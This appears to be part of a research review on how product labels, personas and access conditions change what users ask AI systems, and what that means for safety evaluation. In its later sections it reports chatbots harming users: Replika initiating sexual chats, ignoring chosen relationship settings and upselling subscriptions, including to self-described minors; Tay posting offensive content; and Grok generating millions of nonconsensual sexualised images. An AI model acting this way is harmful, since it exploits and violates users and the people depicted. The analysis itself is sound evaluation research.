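Much larger differences appear in the traffic of OpenRouter, which sells access to more than 300 models through a single service. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 100 trillion tokens of this traffic. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write. Roleplay accounted for about 52% of the tokens on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On Chinese open-weight models, it accounted for about 33%, less than programming and technology combined.

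The researchers never saw the prompts. OpenRouter ran a Google text classifier on a random sample of about 0.25% of them and passed on the category labels, which exist only from May 2025. The classifier read at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. The sample came from customers who had agreed to share their data in return for a discount, which people with sexual or otherwise sensitive prompts had a reason to refuse. Because the discount appeals to people who care about price, the sample probably leans towards users who would pick cheap models anyway.

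Aubakirova and colleagues define roleplay differently in the PDF and web versions of their study. The PDF counts adult content as roleplay, where it makes up about 15% of tokens. The web version lists adult content as a separate category. In both versions most roleplay consists of role-playing games, so the 52% figure does not measure the share of requests that are harmful.

A use's share of tokens can differ from its share of users or conversations. Chat applications usually resend the whole conversation with each new message, so long conversations use far more tokens than short ones. If every exchange adds 200 tokens, a chat with ten exchanges uses about 11,000 tokens, and one with a hundred uses about a million. A modest number of people with very long stories could account for half of the tokens.

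The breakdown by model maker shows how specialised the traffic is:

| Maker | Main uses on OpenRouter in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Programming and technology, over 80% together |
| DeepSeek | Roleplay, casual chat and entertainment, often over two thirds |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Programming, 40% to 60% |
| OpenAI | Science at first, later programming and technology at 29% each |
| Google | A wide mix, with programming down to about 18% |
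| xAI | Programming, often over 80%, until late November |

An evaluator who took $p$ from Anthropic's traffic and applied it to a product built on DeepSeek's models would mostly test the wrong things.

### Whether looser filters explain the roleplay

Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that roleplayers choose open-weight models because these have fewer content filters. If they are right, a reputation for permissiveness attracts a particular kind of use, which would matter a lot for deployment framing. Checks against their own data give mixed results.

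People use DeepSeek models mainly for roleplay and chat, and Qwen models mainly for code. Both are Chinese open-weight models, so open weights can't fully explain the difference. The two may well filter content differently, but the study doesn't measure filters. Alibaba markets some Qwen models under the name "Coder", and Qwen's popularity with programmers could come from that name or from how the models were trained.

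Price is a serious rival explanation, because long roleplay uses a lot of tokens and DeepSeek's V3 model cost about $0.39 per million, compared with about $1.94 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Aubakirova and colleagues play down price in general because a model that was 10% cheaper had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, though they describe hobbyists as very sensitive to cost. Their comparison is also between models of very different quality, so it doesn't show what roleplayers would do if one model's price changed.

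The timing also suggests that filters were not the only cause. Closed models, which people can use only through a company's service, handled about 70% of roleplay tokens in May 2025 and 42% by late 2025. Open-weight models presumably had looser filters in May too, so something else must have changed, most likely the arrival of better open-weight models. Filters could still matter if people wanted a permissive model all along and were waiting for a good one.

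xAI's traffic provides the closest thing to a natural experiment. It was overwhelmingly programming until late November 2025, when the shares of technology, roleplay and academic work rose noticeably. The change coincided with xAI giving its model away through some consumer applications, and Aubakirova and colleagues think that this brought in many people who weren't developers. They infer this from the timing alone. If they are right, free access changed the request distribution within weeks, without any loosening of filters.

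Another complication is that many people on OpenRouter use applications whose developers pick the model. These people respond to how the application is presented, and a developer running a roleplay site might choose DeepSeek purely on cost.

This evidence calls for some caution because the study's authors work for OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm. OpenRouter's business depends on customers wanting many different models, and one of the study's main conclusions is that they do. Outsiders also can't rerun the classification. These concerns don't show that the usage shares are wrong, but the authors' explanation about filters is an interpretation they didn't test. They could test it by offering the same model at the same price with and without a filter.

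### The same models through a different entrance

The way researchers collect conversations also selects users. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M show this well because their creators set up the access themselves.

WildChat's creators gave people free use of OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in exchange for permission to publish their conversations. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), users needed no account and avoided the rate limits on regular accounts. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected from a demonstration site and from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare models' answers.

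WildChat's creators calculated that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user turns in WildChat and 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Yan and colleagues cite these figures alongside their own 2.9% for ShareChat. OpenAI may have updated the tool between the two studies, so small differences mean little, but WildChat's rate is about twice that of either other dataset.

In ShareChat, 2.8% of ChatGPT users' turns were flagged, less than half the rate in WildChat, where people also used OpenAI's models but reached them in a different way. That gap is larger than the one between ChatGPT and Grok within ShareChat.

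WildChat's users knew that researchers were watching, and Yan and colleagues expect people to behave better when they know this. If that effect exists, something else outweighed it. Free and anonymous access is an obvious candidate, since users had no account to lose. The sharing filter probably also contributes by keeping some flagged conversations out of ShareChat. Neither is deployment framing in the strict sense. WildChat's page did have a different name and description from ChatGPT's, but nobody can say how much that added.

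According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), the standard public version of WildChat-4.8M, a later and larger release, has 3.20 million conversations after the removal of 1.54 million toxic ones, about a third of the full collection. That share isn't comparable with the earlier 6.05%, because it counts whole conversations and covers a longer period. Anyone who uses the standard version to estimate how often people make harmful requests will get a number that is far too low.

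Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt $\neq$ Adapt*, found that 39% of the remaining conversations begin with a long block of text that at least 100 conversations share, which suggests automated use. The most common block tells the model to play a character called Zexy in a group chat for an online game. It has about 200,000 copies, so a single script can shift the statistics of the whole collection.

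Hicke and Tomlinson also compared WildChat with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, using the same classifier for both and leaving out the period with the most automated traffic. Among people active on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6% of use in WildChat and 3.5% in Copilot. Programming made up 14.5% of use in WildChat and 5.1% in Copilot. WildChat's users as a whole most resembled Copilot's heaviest users.

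This seems to conflict with *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), which reports that nearly 95% of WildChat's users had only one conversation. The conflict probably arises because WildChat identifies users by a scrambled form of their internet address. Someone who returns from another network counts as a new person, so many experienced users could appear to have visited only once.

People also react to answers differently across collections. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked at replies to answers that users could have checked. Users questioned or disputed the answer in 30.3% of cases in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat. The models, collection methods and users' countries all differed, and any of these could explain the gap.

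These problems also affect work that relies on WildChat. Yu and colleagues used it to calculate their calibrated frequencies, which therefore describe use of an anonymous free service on a site popular with AI enthusiasts.

### One provider, several products

Comparing products from the same company removes some of the differences in models and rules. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) groups its ordinary chat product with Cowork, which handles longer tasks, and compares that group with Claude Code, its programming tool.

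Personal use made up about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and almost 50% at weekends. Claude Code and the programming interface had lower shares. So $p$ varies by day of the week as well as by product, and an evaluator who samples only from Tuesday to Thursday will miss the weekend rise in personal use.

Claude decided more for itself in Claude Code. A classifier rated this on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher there. Anthropic attributes about a third of the gap to Claude Code users wanting different kinds of output, and the rest to people delegating more when they do the same task. A typical conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in chat or Cowork, while the typical Claude Code session had a single prompt.

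Claude Code sessions use Opus, a more capable model, far more often, which may explain part of the gap between products. But the gap was still 0.26 points among conversations with the mid-sized Sonnet, and Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model.

That is reasonable, but "the product" includes the users and the tool as well as the label. Claude Code can carry out a long task on its own, which gives people a practical reason to delegate. It also has different users. In a linked survey of about 9,700 users, women did a smaller share of their sessions in Claude Code than men, even after Anthropic adjusted for occupation. The report doesn't compare the same person in both products, and it measures delegation, not harmful requests.

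A new product can also change the requests that an older one receives. For the March edition, Anthropic sampled a week of traffic from February 2026. Coding was still the largest use, at 35%. However, The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that coding was moving from the chat site to the programming interface, where Claude Code makes up a growing share of the traffic.

Suppose coding makes up 35% of a chat product's requests and never causes a safety failure. If all of it moves to a separate tool, the chat product has the same number of failures in 65% as many requests, so its failure rate rises by 54%. This happens even though users make the same requests overall and the chat product keeps the same name, model and rules.

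### How much of this is framing

Across these products and collections, the share of user turns flagged by OpenAI's tool ranges from 1.3% on Perplexity to 6.05% in WildChat, an almost fivefold difference. Even if sharing habits and automated traffic exaggerate this difference, it is large enough to make using one product's request distribution for another a bad idea. The effect of framing could also be larger than this range suggests, because differences in price or features could offset it.

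The comparisons that come closest to holding the model constant all change something other than the product's label. WildChat changed the conditions of access, xAI changed the price, and Claude Code changed what the tool can do. These comparisons show that people's requests change with the circumstances in which they use a model, but they don't show whether the label has a similar effect.

The logs are somewhat more informative about whether changes come from new users or existing ones. Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 randomly chosen Copilot users over six months in 2024. Over that time, simple lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of all tasks, while the share of research and writing rose. Individual users changed little. The shifts across the whole population were about three times as large, and they came mainly from new users with different habits.

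In the mixture formula, $w$ changed a lot and $q$ only a little. This gives some support to the view that a new presentation would affect requests mostly by changing who uses the product. But Copilot's users weren't responding to a relabelling, and people who keep their habits in a stable product might drop them when a new mode invites them to try something else. The study also covers everyday tasks, and adversarial probing may be less habitual than asking for recipes.

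None of these collections follows one person across products. Amani and colleagues' donors formed four separate groups, one for each chatbot. Many people use more than one chatbot, and if they donated all their histories, researchers could compare what the same person asks Grok and Claude. That would remove the differences between users, but people would still choose which product to ask according to what each does well.

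## Experiments and chat logs on descriptions and personas

Four experiments published between 2020 and 2026 controlled who saw which description, which is not possible with usage logs. They are fairly good evidence that a description can change how people use a system. None measured attempts to break safety rules, so they apply to adversarial probing only by analogy. Most of the evidence on personas comes from chat logs and app reviews, where each character belongs to a different system with different users.

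### Overselling and underselling a model

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, came closest to testing deployment framing on its own. They recruited 162 people in the United States from a pool of paid study participants and gave each person one of six models, three GPT models from OpenAI and three Claude models from Anthropic. Before using the model, each person saw a landing page with a name, a release year, and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page was often false, for example describing GPT-5 to someone about to use GPT-3.5, or the reverse.

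Each family had a weak, a medium and a strong model. The researchers paired every model with every description in its family, which made 18 combinations, and randomly assigned nine people to each. The page therefore overstated the model's ability to 54 people, described it accurately to 54, and understated it to 54.

With the model's help, participants tried to reproduce a picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and made up funny phrases from sets of letters. The groups behaved most differently on the last of these, the acronym task. Oversold participants sent the most messages, and theirs were the shortest, with the shortest pauses. They tended to give orders, such as telling the model to write something funnier. Undersold participants sent fewer, longer messages and more often built on what the model had written.

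Oversold participants also copied more from the model. On a scale where 1 means identical text, their final acronyms had a similarity of 0.32 to the model's wording, compared with 0.17 for undersold participants and 0.15 for those with an accurate page. The differences in messaging were weak and inconsistent on the picture task and small on the job application.

The description on the landing page made no significant difference to the quality of the finished work, but people with stronger models got better results. GPT-5 graded the work. Human graders didn't agree with one another very well, and GPT-5 agreed with them to about the same degree.

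Morabito and colleagues attribute the differences in messaging to the descriptions. But the three groups also used different models, because the researchers could not oversell the best model in a family or undersell the worst.

| Model actually used | Oversold | Matched | Undersold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest in its family | 36 people | 18 people | 0 |
| Middle | 18 people | 18 people | 18 people |
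| Strongest in its family | 0 | 18 people | 36 people |

Two thirds of the oversold group had one of the weakest models, and two thirds of the undersold group had one of the strongest. People may send short, rapid messages because the model keeps giving them poor answers, regardless of the landing page. This would fit the image experiment by Jahani and colleagues, where people wrote longer prompts for the better model without knowing which one they had.

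The analysis of output quality adjusts for the model people used, but the reported comparisons of messaging don't. The existing data could still separate the effect of the description from that of the model, because every model appeared equally often under every description. Comparing the 54 people who saw the top description with the 54 who saw the bottom one would balance out the actual models.

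The study's other limitations matter less. The researchers recorded 17 measures of behaviour on each of three tasks, 51 in all, and didn't correct their p-values for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce two or three differences among the 51. The difference in copying is too strong to be one of these, with p below 0.0001 across the three groups. The acronym task always came last, so the larger effect there could come from the task being open-ended or from the time people had already spent with the model. Participants also had to pass a three-question check before starting, which probably made them more aware of the description than most people who click past a landing page.

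If overselling does make people send more and shorter messages, it will affect failure rates measured per turn. Suppose one description leads people to spread the same request over three messages instead of one. The product then has three times as many turns, so its failure rate per turn falls by two thirds even though the number of failures is the same.

The result also suggests how a label could increase probing. An "unfiltered" label could lead users to expect a permissive system, much as the landing page led participants to expect a capable one. Users with that expectation may treat a refusal as a glitch and quickly try again, as the oversold participants did when they didn't get a good joke. This would make probing more persistent even among people who had no plan to break rules. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

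### Describing an AI's values

Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, varied what people knew about an AI's opinions rather than its ability. They asked 149 people in India and the US to write two short texts each on subjects such as a favourite food or holiday, using an editor that offered to complete their sentences. Three of the four groups first saw a chart of the AI's answers to 15 questions from an international opinion survey, the World Values Survey, on topics such as the importance of family, work and religion.

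The AI wrote 36.4% of the final text in the group that saw no chart and 23.8%, about a third less, in the group that saw the chart before answering any questions about their own values. The other two chart groups answered the values questions first, and one of them then saw its own answers beside the AI's. Both relied on the AI less than the no-chart group did, but not significantly less. The average reduction across all three chart groups was 20%.

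The one significant result is weaker than it looks. The number of observations in the test shows that Gao and colleagues counted every text separately, although each person wrote two. If each person relied on the AI equally in both texts, the correct one-sided p-value would be about 0.04, which is above the study's threshold of 0.0167. The correct value is probably between that and the published one, which is below 0.01. The chart also wasn't the only difference between the two groups, because only the people who saw no chart had answered the 15 values questions before writing.

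The AI's suggestions appeared automatically as people typed, so nobody in this experiment asked it for anything. The chart affected how much of the AI's text people kept. The model's input was whatever the person had written so far, so people who kept less of its text sent it more of their own. Texts from the group that saw the chart first were also less similar to one another, with an average similarity of 0.46 instead of 0.53. If the effect is real, the description slightly changed the distribution of requests even though everyone had the same assignments.

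### Warmth, competence and a hidden human

An older experiment kept the system's ability constant by using people in place of a model. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, told participants that they would plan a trip with a bot. But the replies came from a customer-support worker who did not know how the researchers had described the bot. The first two studies had 260 participants in total.

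The researchers chose descriptions that differed in warmth and competence, which psychologists regard as the two main ways people judge each other. Participants read that the bot was modelled on a "trained professional travel assistant" (warm and competent), a "shrewd travel executive" (cold but competent), a "toddler" (warm but incompetent) or an "inexperienced teenager" (cold and incompetent). A fifth group read no description.

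After planning the trip, people were more willing to cooperate with the agent if it had been described as warm or as having little competence. Khadpe and colleagues attribute the effect of competence to people judging the agent against their expectations, so that an agent described as a toddler seems impressive when it can book flights.

A third study described a system to 80 new people and asked how they felt about it, without letting them use it. Promising more competence made them more interested.

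| Average answer on a scale from 1 to 5 | High competence | Low competence | High warmth | Low warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to try the system, before use | 2.95 | 1.50 | 2.48 | 1.96 |
| Willing to cooperate, before use | 2.80 | 1.58 | 2.53 | 1.85 |
| Willing to cooperate, after use | 3.69 | 4.39 | 4.23 | 3.85 |

The two cooperation scores aren't quite comparable, because the score before use included a question about tolerating errors, while the score after use included one about helping the agent. But the reversal is large, and it fits the distinction between user selection and behaviour change, since a description that attracts people can also make them less cooperative once they start using the agent.

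More interest doesn't necessarily mean different requests, though, since a description that doubled interest among both ordinary users and probers would leave the mix of requests unchanged. With 20 people per description, the third study was too small to show whether different kinds of people preferred different descriptions. Participants also only said what they would do, without having to download anything.

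The first study also recorded behaviour. Conversations with agents described as warm averaged 101 words, compared with 82 for cold ones, and lasted about four minutes longer. The researchers found that people with a warm agent tended to ask more questions and explore what it could do. They were surprised to find no significant differences in the kinds of words people used, and suggest that the task was too structured to allow much variation.

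The implications for safety are unclear. Someone who explores more will probably run into a system's limits more often, but someone who feels cooperative may be less inclined to try to get past them. The results also rest on very few descriptions. When the second study compared five levels of competence, people were more willing to keep using the agent described as a "toddler" than most of the others, and the remaining four did not differ significantly from one another. The effect of low competence may come largely from the word "toddler", which is an odd and rather funny way to describe a travel agent.

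### Beliefs about a chatbot's motives

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) randomly divided 310 participants into three groups and gave each group a different description of a mental health companion chatbot before they talked to it. One group read that the chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about them, and the third that it was manipulative. About half of the participants then used a chatbot built on GPT-3, an early large language model, and the rest used a version of ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows simple rules.

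People didn't always believe the description they read. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of those who read that the chatbot was caring believed it, as did 79% of those who read that it had no motives, but only 44% of those who read that it was manipulative. A company's description can affect requests only if users believe it, and these users had about half an hour to judge the chatbot for themselves.

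The description clearly affected trust in GPT-3, which averaged 5.13 out of 7 with the caring description, 4.59 with the neutral one and 3.81 with the manipulative one. Average trust in ELIZA was around 2 in every group. A description may matter little when a system is so poor that people give up on it regardless.

The description strongly affected people's opinions but had no detectable effect on how much they talked. With GPT-3, conversations averaged between 42 and 45 messages in all three groups, and the differences could easily be due to chance.

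This study's best-known claim is that beliefs about the AI reinforce themselves. MIT News reports that conversations became more positive over time when the user believed the AI was empathetic, and more negative when the user thought the opposite. If so, a description could affect requests more as a conversation goes on.

The supplementary data support only part of this. Two automatic tools scored how positive each message was. Among people who thought the GPT-3 chatbot was manipulative, the users' messages became more negative on both scores, by roughly 0.08 over 40 messages on a scale from −1 to 1. Among those who thought it was caring, the users' messages showed no significant trend on either score, and the chatbot's messages became slightly more positive on one.

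These trends are also observational, although the study was randomised, because the researchers grouped people by the motive they perceived, not by the description they had read. They asked about that motive after the conversation, so a bad conversation might well have led someone to decide that the chatbot had been manipulative. Comparing the three assigned groups would avoid this problem.

### Participants with no reason to break the rules

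All four experiments gave people harmless assignments, and in three of them the researchers excluded participants or responses that strayed from the task. Morabito and colleagues replaced six people whose conversations had nothing to do with the tasks, such as those who asked trivia questions or made unrelated images. Khadpe and colleagues discarded data from people who didn't follow the task, and Gao and colleagues dropped texts that didn't answer the question. These exclusions made sense for what the researchers wanted to know, but a study of probing needs to count people who ignore the assignment to see what else the system will do.

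Morabito and colleagues also accepted only people whose earlier work on the recruitment site had an approval rate of at least 98%, and offered a $10 bonus for the best result on each task. People who depend on a good record for paid work are unlikely to spend the session asking for something forbidden, so a description could affect probing much more than this kind of study would detect.

The study of motives is a partial exception because its task was looser. Participants had to decide whether to recommend the chatbot to a friend, and some tested it to decide. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe people presenting it with mental health problems or asking directly about its abilities.

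Their logs might therefore be worth reanalyzing to test whether probing differed between the three groups. Conversations with GPT-3 had about 43 messages each. If half of those came from the user, each group sent more than 1,000 messages, which is above the 430 per group needed to detect a sixfold rise in probing in the earlier worked example. Messages from the same person aren't independent, but the test could still detect a large effect, and it would only require classifying a few thousand messages.

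### Sexual abuse and female personas

A persona usually changes more than a description does, because a character with a name and a personality tends to speak differently, which can alter the model's responses as well as the requests. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) examined the effect of speaking style by comparing eight agent personalities that differed in attitude, authority and reasoning. The personalities had no significant effect on how much people trusted the agent overall or how much empathy they felt. Like most of the results above, these concern people's opinions rather than their requests.

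Logs contain actual messages, and researchers have mainly used them to study abuse. Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021), in *ConvAbuse*, collected conversations with three systems:

| System | What it was for | Contact with users | Persona | Dates of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alana v2 | Social conversation, for an Amazon competition | Voice | Female name and voice | 2017–2018 |
| CarbonBot | Persuading people to offset the carbon from their flights | Text, on Facebook Messenger | No gender | 2019–2020 |
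| ELIZA | Imitating a psychotherapist | Text, on a research institute's website | Female-sounding name | 2002–2007 |

Eight gender studies students labelled 6,837 user messages, with at least three students reading each one. About 20% of their labels marked a message as abusive. Sexual harassment was the most common type of abuse, and 92% of the abuse was aimed at the system itself.

Alana v2 received significantly more sexual harassment and sexist abuse than CarbonBot or ELIZA. A chi-squared test, which checks whether a difference between proportions is larger than chance would produce, gave a statistic of 67.69 for the comparison with CarbonBot and 181.72 for ELIZA, both with p below 0.01.

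The sample sizes for these tests, 2,505 and 3,914, are very close to the number of abusive labels for each pair of systems. The tests therefore seem to compare what kind of abuse each system received, not how often it received any. They also seem to count every message about three times, once for each person who labelled it. Dividing the test statistics by three leaves about 23 and 61, still far above the 6.6 needed for significance at the 1% level, so the difference is probably real. A few users who sent a lot of abuse could still strongly influence it.

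The data can't show how common abuse was on each system. For Alana v2 and ELIZA, the researchers picked conversations with different proportions of offensive keywords. For CarbonBot, they labelled all the data because there was so little. The shares of abusive labels, 27.2% for Alana v2 and 6.7% for CarbonBot, partly reflect this difference in sampling.

The larger difficulty is that these were different systems, used in different situations. Some people were chatting aloud with a device at home, while others were reading about carbon offsets on Facebook, and the ELIZA data are more than a decade older. Alana v2 and ELIZA both had female-sounding names, and Cercas Curry and colleagues suggest that a name alone may not lead to strong gender stereotyping. But because the two systems differed in purpose and period as well as voice, the gap between them can't establish what the voice contributed.

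*Gender affordances of conversational agents* (Brahnam and De Angeli, 2012) analyses the logs of nine chatbots. Six had a visible body (three male and three female), two had none (one male and one female), and one appeared as a robot. The female chatbots received more sexualised abuse than the male ones. Because the study included several chatbots of each gender, the result is less likely to come from the quirks of one system. However, users may have chosen which chatbot to talk to, and counting words from a dictionary of sexual slang doesn't show whom an insult was meant for.

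Abuse also differs from probing, because an insult contains no request and a model can usually respond to it safely. Sexual remarks are more relevant to an evaluator, since some are requests for content that the provider forbids. If a flirtatious persona doubled the share of such requests, they would contribute twice as much to the failure rate, even if the model handled them no worse. The logs make such a shift plausible for female personas, but they can't be used to estimate its size.

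### Tay and Xiaoice

Microsoft's chatbots Tay and Xiaoice both had the persona of a teenage girl and used the same underlying technology. Xiaoice gained millions of users in China. Microsoft withdrew Tay within 16 hours of its release on Twitter in 2016, after it attracted trolls and produced offensive posts.

Khadpe and colleagues point out that Microsoft presented Xiaoice as a sympathetic listener and Tay as an AI with "zero chill". When 50 people rated the descriptions of five chatbots, they judged Tay's to be competent but very cold and Xiaoice's to be warm. This fits the experimental finding that people cooperate more with an agent they expect to be warm. People could also have read a description like Tay's as an invitation to provoke it.

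At least three rival explanations are possible. The chatbots served different countries, with different norms about what people say to a machine and different consequences for saying it. They also ran on different platforms. Tay replied in public, so anyone who made it say something outrageous had an audience, while a private conversation offers much less reward. Finally, the trolling may have been organised. A small group that had agreed to corrupt Tay could have done so regardless of its profile, and we could learn little from that group about how ordinary users respond to a description.

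Tay also learned from its conversations, so the trolls changed the system as well as the requests it received. Its offensive posts would then have drawn more people who wanted to join in. Even complete logs might not show how much of the traffic the original description caused.

The other three chatbots add little evidence. Replika and Woebot had warm descriptions and did well. Mitsuku's description was also warm, but up to 30% of the messages it received were antisocial, which Khadpe and colleagues link to its unusually high perceived competence. With five chatbots and two dimensions, it's easy to find an explanation for every outcome. Khadpe and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove a causal effect and warn against attributing the outcomes to the descriptions alone.

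Tay's successor, Zo, is in some ways a better comparison than Xiaoice because Microsoft released it for a similar audience, with a friendlier description. But after the Tay scandal, Microsoft had good reason to change the safeguards as well as the description.

### Companion personas and their advertising

Replika's later history makes it a less clear success. Its maker presents it as a caring companion, and it had more than 10 million registered users by October 2024. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 Replika reviews written between 2017 and 2023 from Google's app store, and used automatic tools to find negative ones that might describe sexual harassment by the chatbot. They checked these by hand and kept 800.

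In 93 of the 800, users described what the researchers call a "seductive marketing scheme", in which the chatbot would begin a romantic or sexual conversation and then offer a paid subscription to continue it. Another 106 complained about unwanted photos, sometimes a blurred sexual image followed in the chat by an advertisement for the paid plan.

Some reviewers said that Replika's chatbot turned sexual within the first few messages. An evaluator who counted sexual messages in its logs might therefore conclude that the companion persona attracts people who want them, when some users were only responding to the chatbot. Looking at early messages would help less than usual, because the chatbot may already have turned sexual by then.

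The reviews show that the persona had attracted people with incompatible expectations. At least 39 reviewers were disappointed because they had wanted a platonic companion, and 21 said they were minors, for whom a sexual reply is a more serious failure. People who had wanted erotic conversation and got it had no reason to complain, so the sample can't show how many users of each kind there were.

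Complaints about harassment peaked at just under 3% of monthly reviews in December 2022, when the company introduced erotic selfies for male avatars. It had allowed them for female avatars a few months earlier. Complaints fell sharply after the company restricted sexual features in early 2023. The timing suggests that the features contributed to the complaints, but the underlying model, the amount of press coverage and the regulatory pressure also changed in the same period.

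User feedback may have made things worse. Replika's chief executive said that from August 2021 the app ran on an in-house model that the company had trained further on user feedback. If Replika's advertising brought in people who rewarded sexual replies, that training would have made the model more sexual for everyone, including those who wanted a friend. One reviewer blamed other users for turning the AI into "a big pervert". Namvarpour and colleagues suggest that the switch to a less constrained model may have contributed to the complaints, though they had no access to the training data.

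Users could choose the kind of relationship they wanted with Replika, such as friend, mentor or romantic partner, and some paid to do so. Reviewers reported that the chatbot ignored these settings. One said it flirted with them even though they had chosen "brother" specifically to prevent that.

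## Mode labels: Grok's "spicy" setting, adult modes and teen versions

xAI's "spicy" setting for Grok looks at first like a clear case of a provocative label inviting abuse. The company introduced the setting in August 2025, and by January 2026 people had used Grok to make sexualised images by the million. But the setting and the images that researchers counted belonged to different products.

### Two products named Grok

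Grok's "spicy" setting is part of Grok Imagine, a tool that makes images and turns them into short videos. *From Taylor to Scarlett* (Ticong, 2025) describes four video presets available at launch to people with a $30 subscription: Custom, Normal, Fun and Spicy. According to PetaPixel's *xAI's Grok AI Lets Users Create 'Spicy' NSFW Images and Videos*, an xAI employee promoted the Spicy preset's ability to produce nudity in a post that has since disappeared. xAI's owner, Elon Musk, said people made more than 34 million images in the first two days.

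Musk's figure isn't evidence about the label, because it counts images of every kind, while the presets applied to videos. One request could also return dozens of images, and a new product has no earlier period to compare with. News outlets that tried the Spicy preset got sexual content from requests that hadn't asked for any. So the preset changed $f$, the chance that a given request leads to a failure, and any effect of its name on $p$ was additional.

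The outcry in January was about Grok's account on X, the social network that xAI owns. Anyone could mention the account under a photograph and ask for a change, and the altered picture appeared as a public reply. People typed these requests into ordinary posts, without choosing a preset. Common Sense Media (2026), a group that reviews technology for families, says the abuse of this account began in summer 2025. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, treats the two products separately and reports that requests to the X account escalated throughout December.

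On 24 December Musk announced a feature for editing images and videos and encouraged people to try it, according to Padilla's *Will Musk's Grok Be Held Accountable for Flood of Sexualized, Fake Images*. The Independent says that X showed users the feature on 29 December. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself with the kind of edit people went on to request. X restricted image-making to paying users on 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), and about a week later it said it would block sexualised edits of real people. Neither restriction covered Grok's separate app and website.

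### What each count measured

Conger, Freedman and Thompson estimated in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (New York Times, 2026) that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days were sexualised images of women. They got the 4.4 million total from Tweet Binder, which collects posts on X. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand.

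The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that Musk has sued over its earlier research on X, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a total of 4.6 million. AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, according to the table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That scales to about 3.0 million images in the full set. The sample included 101 sexualised images of people who were probably children, which scales to about 23,000.

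AI Forensics published the first large count, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), which collected 20,000 images requested by 8,500 users and classified them with a Google model. Genevieve Oh, a researcher, followed the account for 24 hours in early January and estimated that it produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). TechSpot gives the sexualised share as 85%.

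| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 85% |

Chance can't explain the gap between 41% and 65%, since the sampling error in CCDH's figure is below one percentage point. CCDH counted men and children as well as women, and the New York Times meant its estimate to be conservative. Oh's figures are harder to reconcile with the others. If 6,700 images an hour is 85% of the total, Grok posted about 190,000 images that day, while the New York Times total implies an average of 490,000 a day. Oh's collection probably missed many images, or the 85% describes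 a different sample.

All four estimates classify outputs. An image doesn't show whether the person in it agreed to the edit, so these shares don't measure how often Grok broke a rule requiring consent. They also leave out every request that Grok refused, so a change in refusals would look the same as a change in what people asked for.

Counts of requests are much smaller. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok's account, and a language model classed at least a quarter of them as requests for images. AI Forensics' later policy brief describes all 50,000 as image requests, but the original report does not. The Guardian's *Hundreds of nonconsensual AI images being created by Grok on X* reports that nearly three quarters of about 500 posts were requests for nonconsensual images. Reuters recorded 102 attempts in ten minutes at the peak, according to Deepfake Watch. *Grok'd*, by CIR,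 a group that investigates online abuse, found 1,641 requests in one hour on 7 January.

CIR searched by keyword, so its data can't show what share of all requests were abusive. Its hourly figure and the Reuters figure, which scales to about 610 an hour, are also well below Oh's 6,700 images an hour. Even allowing for counts taken at different times and requests that produced more than one image, the searches almost certainly missed most of the requests.

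### A baseline for volume but not for the mix

Conger and colleagues report in The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days* that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts of 31 December. The total then rose fourteenfold. At the peak, they report, Grok posted nearly 600,000 images a day.

The sexualised share for the earlier nine days was not reported. Even if all the images from those days had been sexualised, the later 1.8 million would still be almost six times as many. The true increase was probably larger, because some of the earlier images must have been harmless.

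The failure rate could still have stayed the same. If half of the images were already sexualised before 31 December, the mix hardly changed, and the number of failures rose because people made far more images. If the earlier share was 5%, the mix changed enormously. Reviewers and victims face the same number of failures in both cases, but a forecast of $p$ from December's traffic would have been badly wrong only in the second.

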